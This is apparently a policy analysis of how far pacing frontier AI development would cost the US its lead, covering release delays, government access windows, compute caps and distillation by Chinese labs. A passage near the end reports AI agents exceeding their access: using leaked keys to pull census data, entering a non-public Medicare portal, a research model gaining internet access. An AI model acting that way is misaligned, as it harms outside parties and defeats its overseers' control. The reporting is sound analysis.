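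On November 30 Amodei announced steps that the threshold had not required. Anthropic had put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were still unsatisfactory in January. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

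Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, but the United States lost less than that because Anthropic's staff kept working on other things and its American rivals were free to keep training. A common threshold that made all of them wait together would have brought the national loss much closer to six weeks. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

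## What does agreeing on release timing give away?

Anthropic's six-week delay held up the training of its next model. A term on release timing instead delays when a company can offer a finished model to customers or the public. In the meantime, the company can use the model internally and train its successor.

Internal use has become more valuable as AI has taken over more of the research, because an unreleased model may still speed up work on the next one. Delaying release therefore shortens the lead in models that customers can use, but not the lead inside the laboratories.

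A company can restrict its internal work as well as its releases. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Extra testing delays customers' access, and an internal pause can also slow research.

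### Five ways to time a release

Signatories could agree on release timing in several forms:

- A fixed waiting period makes every signatory wait the same number of days before releasing a finished model.
- A staged release gives the model to trusted users first and to the public later.
- Government access lets officials examine a model before the company's customers get it.
- An agreed order or date makes signatories release together or in turn, so that none can win customers by going early.
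- Withholding means not releasing a model at all, or not until its developer has fixed whatever made it dangerous.

A model can pass through several of these. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release, and in April 2026 gave selected partners a preview. On June 9 it released Fable 5, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* as the first model of that class for general use.

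Staged release keeps some of the benefits that a fixed wait would postpone. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, who had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But customers who aren't on the list of trusted users get no early access, and that probably includes most foreign customers.

An agreed release date keeps signatories from losing customers to one another, but no domestic company sells a new model during the wait. Customers who want the best model would still have little reason to go abroad. If the signatories lead by six months and wait one month, their existing models would be about five months ahead of anything outsiders sell. Outsiders would mostly win customers who were already tempted by lower prices.

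### What a delay costs

Willison quotes a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% within a quarter, to more than $40 billion, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. The increase is about $10 billion a year, so delaying the launch by a month would have postponed at most about $860 million in revenue. If OpenAI had taken all of that out of a $25 billion training budget, the low end of Alexander's range for GPT-6, it would have cut the budget by 3.5%. Using the conversion applied earlier to his figures, OpenAI would have lost five to ten days of progress.

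The real loss would be smaller, because GPT-5.6 did not cause the whole rise and serving customers costs money. The richest companies could also absorb the loss without training less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

A company also learns things from customers that it can't learn from its own tests. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. The company also learned how few businesses wanted the model at its price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending records from a corporate card company, found that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (small units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic in roughly its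 first month.

That finding also suggests that a short delay would do little harm to the wider economy. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that companies that rely on frontier models but don't build them could get new abilities later if the government reviews models before release. But even when Fable 5 was available, most businesses used a cheaper model. Security teams have more to lose from a delay, because getting a better model a few weeks earlier may let them find a flaw before an attacker does.

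A one-month delay in releasing an American model could lose some customers for years, perhaps for good, because a company that has spent months adapting a Chinese model has little reason to drop it when the American one arrives. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the legal software company Harvey built its newest model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model it developed from Alibaba's Qwen. Price and control seem to have mattered more than release delays in these cases, though. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50.

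### What a delay keeps from copiers

Holding a model back can also hurt outsiders, because they need access to a model to distill it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
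|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, operating computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek in its memo to Congress, and Beijing has rejected such accusations as groundless. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself says distillation is a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models.

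The accusations are better evidence that copying happened than of how much it helped. Roya News reports that American officials put the laboratories' losses at billions of dollars a year in profits, but that estimate doesn't measure how much copying improved the Chinese models. Anthropic's counts are hard to interpret because DeepSeek made fewer than 1% of the exchanges, yet built one of the strongest Chinese models. It may have needed little from Claude, copied other models instead, or learned a lot from a few well-chosen questions. Independent figures don't settle the question either, since Gan's 81% for absorbed knowledge covers far more than distillation.

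There is better evidence that copiers care about release dates. Anthropic caught MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the newest outputs more than older ones, and a 30-day wait would have delayed its access to them.

This changes the earlier example, in which a 30-day wait cut a six-month lead in released models to five months for good. Suppose that half of the outsider's speed comes from copying released models, and that copying closes a twelfth of the remaining gap each month. Once the newest American model on sale is a month older, the outsider is only five months behind it and has less to copy. Its speed falls to

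$$0.5 + \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.92$$

and the public lead starts to recover. After a year it is back to about 5.6 months, and eventually it returns to six. The lead inside the laboratories meanwhile grows from six months toward seven, because the outsider is following models that are always a month older than they would have been.

If outsiders copy enough, the signatories lose nothing in the long run by delaying releases, and the delay even helps their laboratories. This holds only if outsiders learn from models on sale. If they learn mainly from published research, stolen files or engineers who change jobs, a delay does not slow them and the public lead stays at five months.

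### The 30-day window

The main American rule on release timing is an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The public may wait longer than 30 days because the trusted partners come first. The order expressly does not authorize a compulsory license.

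The May draft of the order gave officials up to 90 days with a model before release, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness. Assuming a six-month public lead and no copying, a 90-day wait would give up half of the lead, a 30-day wait a sixth and a 14-day wait about a thirteenth. Developers can do some of their own final testing while officials have the model, so the review window may delay release by less than its full length. No published data isolate the window's effect on foreign competitors.

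### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, sending Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

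In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government issued the directive because officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw too narrow to justify a recall. The government later allowed release to named trusted partners. On July 1, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

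Anthropic had not agreed to this and had no time to warn its customers, so the withdrawal was probably more disruptive than a planned delay would be. It is still the best test of what happens when a leading American model becomes unavailable while the rest stay on sale.

Chinese companies got good publicity. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Zhipu's shares rose more than 30% the following Monday, after it released GLM-5.2. Zhipu wrote on social media that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people".

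Its gain in users is harder to interpret. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, compiled weekly traffic figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of competing models. The withdrawal came on June 12, in the middle of the second week in the table.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
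| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The blog's author concluded that Zhipu took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but much of Zhipu's new traffic may have come from the other four Chinese companies, which together lost 8.5 points between the second week and the fourth, more than Zhipu gained. The combined share of all five fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%. Companies outside the table gained nearly five points, and some of those may be Chinese too. Anthropic's loss is also smaller if measured from the week before Fable 5 came out, at 1.5 points instead of 3.1. And GLM-5.2 was a strong, cheap new model that would have attracted users anyway.

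OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around. Ramp's spending records cover a broader group of American businesses, and they show no shift toward Chinese models that the withdrawal could explain. The table combines figures from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, its July update and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

| 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
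| Businesses paying Anthropic | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| Businesses paying OpenAI | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| AI-buying businesses using platforms that offer open and Chinese models | 5.8% | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June, the month of the withdrawal. Use of the platforms in the last row grew by about a quarter of a point a month from January, both before and after the withdrawal. Of the businesses that used them in June, 96.4% also paid Anthropic or OpenAI. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which draws on card records from Slash, another financial company, found that the two American companies together received 97.5% of spending on AI platforms in June and 97.8% in July.

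Ramp's evidence is weak because it covers American businesses, while the government's order was aimed at foreigners. Gordon quotes consultants who expected foreign governments and companies to look harder at Chinese models, as well as Mistral, Cohere and systems of their own. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, which would have moved a customer from Anthropic to another American company. Nobody has published figures on how many foreign customers left.

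A short withdrawal can do lasting damage if buyers expect another. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cut its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value to about $627 billion during the ban and raised it toward $720 billion afterwards, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists lost revenue and harm to its reputation among the risks. Anthropic also warns there that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less-regulated regions grow faster, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are not evidence that customers had gone to China.

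### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

On June 26, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, initially released them only to about 20 organizations the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had been forced to pull its models. OpenAI still objected to making such access a long-term default, saying it would keep the best tools from businesses, security teams and partners abroad. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that general release followed on July 9, after what Altman called "many changes".

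Foreign competitors made no visible gain from the 13-day delay. OpenAI's share of American business customers slipped by 0.1 percentage points in June and recovered in July, and its small share of OpenRouter traffic rose. The Chinese lead on OpenRouter began before either restriction. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) found Chinese models in the top five places in mid-July, but Chinese companies already had two-thirds of the traffic in the first week of June.

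A longer preview might have hurt OpenAI more because a rival model was about to come out. Kimi K3 was released on July 16, a week after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. If the preview had lasted 30 days, K3 would have competed with OpenAI's previous model for its first ten days.

OpenAI made its next major change of plan on its own when, on September 28, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had also paused its most advanced training the week before, so the cancellation was not purely a release delay.

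MacRumors (2026) reported on November 23, only eight weeks after the cancellation, that OpenAI was bringing GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's chat tab. There are no published data on whether foreign competitors gained users or revenue in those weeks, and Ramp's figures above stop in August.

### When the loss grows

Withholding a model indefinitely gives away more than a fixed wait, because the public lead keeps shrinking for as long as the model stays off the market. If outsiders copied nothing, a six-month public lead would disappear in six months, as it would if the signatories stopped development. But a company that has kept working can regain the lead on the day it releases its best model, though customers who have rebuilt their products around an open-weight model may not return.

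A fixed wait also holds back more improvement as research speeds up. METR calculated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about two, and at that rate a 30-day wait holds back as much improvement as a 60-day wait did before. If research continues to accelerate, the models customers can use will fall further behind the laboratories' own in capability each year under the same rule.

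A release delay affects AI companies less because their own researchers can use a model while everyone else waits. It is harder on businesses that need the newest abilities, security teams outside the trusted group, and foreign customers, who may be the last to get access. The United States could therefore lose ground in adoption and foreign sales even while American laboratories kept or extended their lead in models. If the agreement also bars signatories from using a finished model internally, the companies lose their partial protection and the release term starts to slow development as well.

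## What does a limit on the pace of development give away?

A company's researchers keep working during a release delay, but a limit on the pace of development slows them too, so signatories lose ground in research as well as on the market. How much they lose depends on the kind of limit, and people use "pacing" both for stopping all training and for keeping the newest model out of the research department for two weeks.

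### Pauses, caps and speed limits

A full pause stops all work on making frontier models more capable, including work on models that a company uses only internally. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a simple way to enforce one. The government would require companies to spend all their computing power on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. The paper presents a pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready.

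A cap limits how much computing power a company may use to improve its models. Lifland and colleagues would set it indirectly, by requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Companies would then have little reason to disguise valuable work as safety research, because their rivals could read it. But foreign competitors could read the published research too, so this version of the cap could give them some knowledge as well as time.

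*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a simpler cap. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and research on capabilities would get no more than 15%. In one illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%.

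A speed limit on recursive self-improvement controls which models companies may use for research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Researchers could still work as hard as they liked, but they would have to use older models.

The Institute for Progress would make any limit conditional. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to new applications or to research that makes automation safer.

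### From a conditional offer to a speed limit

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow or pause its development if other developers verifiably did the same. A company that makes such an offer gives nothing away until the others accept, and after that it loses ground only to developers outside the deal.

Amodei's September essay went further, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators immediately. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the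 law is an obstacle. He also wanted governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

He also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. By his own rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and a lead of four to eight months is too short for a delay of a year or two. Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would be long enough. His plan therefore depends on those controls as well as on restraint by American companies.

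In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this limit on itself.

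Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the company to lose much business to rivals because of its restraint, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Some critics thought Anthropic's offer was far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous abilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

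### Why this term is supposed to cost the most

A limit on pace slows the research that produces the signatories' lead, so they can lose more ground every month, as in the earlier worked example. Outsiders gain by carrying on as before, without having to steal a model or win over a customer.

Speaker Mike Johnson's objection to a moratorium fits this argument, but Amodei also opposes a moratorium, so the two disagree less than their supporters suggest. David Sacks took the White House Accord, which does not limit the pace of development, as proof that the companies are responsible. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to the slowdown itself and agrees with Trump that winning is what counts.

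In a *Washington Post* column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) explains why losing the lead in AI might matter so much. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in long-range missiles during the Cold War, the United States could catch up by building missiles faster. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who thinks AI is different because better AI builds better AI. A country that fell behind would have worse tools than its rival for improving its models, and might never catch up. Brose's company sells AI-driven weapons and has an interest in the race, but his argument would hold if AI improved itself quickly enough.

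Amodei replies that progress will still seem fast after a slowdown. He expects coordinated pacing to allow time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei adds in the November essay that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

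Bauschard finds a contradiction in the view, shared by Amodei and his critics, that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

### How far each proposal would slow the leaders

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay several of these measures would cause. Its members want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate what his proposals would achieve. The figures for waiting periods and Anthropic's pre-training delay come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

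| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training | Two to three days |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Two weeks for full automation of AI research, four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | Two months and 3.5 to five months |
| A 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

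Lifland estimates, using his model, that the six-week postponement delays Anthropic by only days because its other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. On that estimate, if every American company postponed for six weeks but kept up its other work, the country would lose far less than six weeks of its lead.

A long waiting period is more serious. If outsiders kept their speed, a 60- to 90-day wait would use up a third of a six-month lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and more than half of it by the time AI could do most office work. The loss grows because each generation of models helps to build the next, so a delay to one also delays those that follow. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models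 with significantly greater capabilities, so companies could argue about which models count.

Larsen and Dean propose a cap that would delay the leaders by more than their whole lead as measured in 2026. They doubt that even a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

The loss from a cap also depends on whether it limits research to a share of a company's computing power or to a fixed amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks AI can complete. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments that use computing power, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in task length. This implies that a company whose research share was cut once, but whose total computing power kept growing, would suffer a one-time loss and eventually progress as fast as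 before, while a company held to a fixed number of chips would keep slowing down.

That model assumes AI cannot improve itself through better software alone. Brose and Amodei worry that it can. If so, a cap on computing power restrains signatories less than they expect, and outsiders need fewer chips to catch up.

### Forethought's case from computing power

The most direct challenge to the idea that pacing gives away a lot comes from Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. He assumes that pacing is wise on safety grounds and asks only whether the US can do it without losing too much ground. He concludes that it can, because its real advantage is a multiyear lead in computing power rather than its models' lead of a few months. He puts the computing advantage at about nine to one.

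Other estimates are similar. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution, puts US computing capacity at seven times China's and the US lead in models at six to nine months. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

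| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Both countries' computing power, according to Parrack | 9 to 1 |
| The same, according to Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 |
| The same in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten | 10 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, according to Epoch AI | 14 to 1 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's total capacity in 2026, from an analysis cited by Anthropic | 25 to 1 |
| A leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart, according to Parrack | 3.5 to 1 |

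The Horinger figure makes a national ratio near nine look plausible, but it can't confirm one, because it compares two sites and China could have more of its chips in smaller centers. Epoch AI says the gap may last because, although China has plenty of energy, Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter article from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Estimates that leave out these chips overstate the American advantage.

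For the speed of research, the relevant ratio is the one between laboratories. A company with 3.5 times as many chips can run 3.5 times as many experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and researchers try their most promising ideas first. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If speed $v$ rises with computing power $C$ as

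$$v \propto C^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3.5} \approx 0.51$$

then research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. A laboratory needs four times the chips to go twice as fast, and one that gives up half its research computing loses only about 30% of its speed.

An American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own research computing. Parrack argues that the United States could slow to that speed without losing its lead and use the remaining computing for safety and security. It could also use twice as much computing for research as China does and pull further ahead.

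If American laboratories really worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, and nothing else helped the Chinese laboratories, the American lead would grow by almost half a month every month. But Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023 and a shorter one in 2026. Something else must supply nearly half of Chinese progress, and copying is the most likely source. That share is close to the one in the middle column of the earlier worked example, in which outsiders got half their speed from copying.

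The table applies Parrack's ratio to a six-month lead. The last column assumes that copying accounts for the rest of the outsider's speed and weakens as the gap closes, as in Gan's model.

| Research computing kept | Speed | Lead after a year if outsiders copy nothing | Lead after a year if outsiders copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 11.7 months | 6 months |
| 65% | 0.8 | 9.3 months | 4.4 months |
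| 29% | 0.53 | 6 months | 2.3 months |
| None (full pause) | 0 | Gone after 11 months | Gone after 8 months |

Signatories that slow to a rival's unaided speed keep their lead only if the rival can't copy them. If it can, they lose nearly four months of their six-month lead in the first year. But a laboratory that runs at 80% of full speed and shuts copiers out ends the year 9.3 months ahead, compared with six months for one that runs at full speed and lets them in. Perfect protection is unrealistic, and Parrack, citing the research organisation RAND, says that American laboratories are not on track to withstand theft by a state. He says one of the main benefits of pacing is the time it gives laboratories to improve security. Without better security, he argues, China could take much of the American lead overnight.

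Parrack also argues that even if Chinese AI caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, it would have (9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17 times as much computing power as China left for other uses. If five American companies each matched China's research computing, instead of just one, the ratio would be 13.

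A cap on research may therefore strengthen a country's position in the use of AI while weakening its position in models. In the illustration from Larsen and Dean, the company ends up with 2.7 times as much computing power for customers, which could lower prices and win back buyers who had switched to cheaper Chinese models. Companies would benefit only if they found the extra customers, and a full pause would eventually leave them selling old models.

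### Where the computing advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections to his argument, one of which is that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. If all of China's computing power counts as one unit, the United States has nine, and an American company that owns a fifth of them has 1.8. That company would still have more computing power than a single national Chinese project, but its speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.35. A company with less than a ninth of the American total would be slower than the Chinese project. The objection is therefore serious for smaller American developers and less so for the largest ones. Parrack partly answers it in his summary, where he says that each leading American laboratory could match half of China's computing power with a small fraction of its own. For a company with a fifth of the American total, that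 fraction would be 28%.

A harder objection to answer is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. Scott Alexander estimated that selling China advanced chips would cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. If each laboratory kept the same share of its country's chips, the leading American one would then have about 0.8 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. It would be the slower of the two even at full speed, and a limit on its pace would make it lose ground faster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note, treats the future of the controls as an open question, since Washington could bargain with Beijing over them or enforce them strictly, and will more likely do something in between. Signatories could reasonably tie their pace to the state of the controls.

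The remaining danger is that the United States misjudges its lead and China pulls ahead. This could easily happen, because evaluators' estimates of the lead differ by several months. By Parrack's figures, an American laboratory that discovered it was two months behind could return to full speed and catch up in a little over four months. Brose would answer that by then the Chinese laboratory would have better AI models helping with its research. How much that matters depends on how much faster research goes with better models.

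### What a lost month is worth now

The one good measurement of how much AI speeds up research is METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Its baseline ran until October 2025, so about a year of better models had roughly doubled the pace.

If that relationship held for a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory would need models about 11 months ahead of its American rival's to make up for a 1.9-fold disadvantage in speed. A two-month lead would raise its research speed by only about 12%. Brose's irrecoverable lead is therefore possible, but it would require a large gap between the models, at least while the American advantage in chips lasts. The estimate rests on one company and one doubling, and the next doubling may come sooner.

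METR's finding also means that a month's pause, like a month's release delay, gives away more. How much an outsider gains depends on whether its research has sped up too. If Chinese research has also doubled in speed, the pause still takes a month off the lead, but a month's lead now represents twice as much progress. If Chinese research has not sped up, outsiders gain only half the ground that the American laboratory could have covered during the pause.

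The public evidence leans towards the first case. CAISI's estimate of the Chinese lag fell between April and July, which would be unexpected if only American companies had sped up. But the gap may have widened again by late November, and public models are a poor guide to unreleased ones, where most of the acceleration would show first.

### Did OpenAI's halts cost more than pacing would?

Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow a laboratory overall, because one that rushes has accidents and then has to stop. He gives OpenAI as an example. After the Hugging Face attack, its agents turned a German software wiki into a message board, used access keys found online to pull American census data, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. The company has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. In August it announced a two-week pause of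 some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In September, the 11-day halt followed, after a research model had gained limited internet access, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total, including failed training runs.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Lifland expects a 14-day waiting period, kept in place while AI automates research, to delay the leaders by two to four weeks. So OpenAI may have lost about as much time in one autumn as this modest limit would delay the leaders over several model generations.

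That comparison probably makes pacing look better than it is. OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training, and staff could do other work during both halts. If Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training delays progress by two or three days, 25 days of partial halts may also have delayed it by much less than 25 days. It is also unclear whether a slower OpenAI would have avoided the accidents, since a company can slow its research and still leave a hole in its test environment. Parrack's argument is strongest if the company uses the time it gains to improve containment, as Anthropic did when it moved staff to security during its postponement.

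When OpenAI stopped, its American rivals could carry on, whereas a limit on every American company would slow them all at once. Measures of the lead don't count the harm careless agents do to strangers, but they would reflect an accident bad enough to make Washington shut down the whole industry. One company's mistakes could then set the country back more than a planned slowdown would. So far this is only a risk, because OpenAI's halts were its own decision.

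### When restraint gives up too much

In a March 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes two options for a single developer. It can "burn a lead", using its advantage to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. The first option lasts only as long as the lead. A developer that drops out can still do and publish safety research, but the remaining developers go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

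Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of how long a leader could pause before a rival caught up, citing a finding by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If the leader paused, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. At Parrack's ratio of nine to one, catching up would take 25 months, with a range of 16 to 44 months because the halving time is uncertain.

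This is far longer than the paused leader's six to 12 months in the earlier example, because Carlsmith calculates it from the gap in chips. Chinese models are only months behind despite that gap, so their developers have evidently made up for most of it. The shorter estimates are a better guide to when Chinese models would catch up. Carlsmith adds that a pause might slow the discovery of better algorithms, while automated research might speed it up.

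He also doubts that the race has to be a prisoner's dilemma, as in Gan's game, where advancing pays whatever the rival does. In his example, there is a 50% chance of human extinction if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and perhaps 10% if neither rushes. Suppose a world led by one's own country is worth 1, a world led by the rival is worth $r$, extinction is worth 0, and a world in which neither rushed falls halfway between the first two. If the rival rushes, rushing pays, because 0.5 is more than $0.4r$. If the rival holds back, holding back pays whenever

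$$0.9 \times \frac{1 + r}{2} > 0.5$$

which is true if $r$ is above about 0.11. Only someone who thinks a rival-led world is barely better than extinction would rush against a rival that was waiting. In that case both countries could settle on going slowly, if each believed the other would. Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't take the danger seriously will rush regardless.

Some of Carlsmith's other arguments support the critics of pacing. He thinks that people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. Democracies could lose their lead by regulating themselves when authoritarian countries do not, or by joining an international agreement that gives the countries behind them time to catch up.

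The agreement might also give knowledge to the countries that are behind. If an international body had to approve each new stage of development, the leading country would have to show inspectors how its models work, and the inspectors could pass that information to a rival government. A domestic regulator could examine the same evidence without this risk. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about national regulation and expects international agreements to be much harder, especially if they have to last more than a few years.

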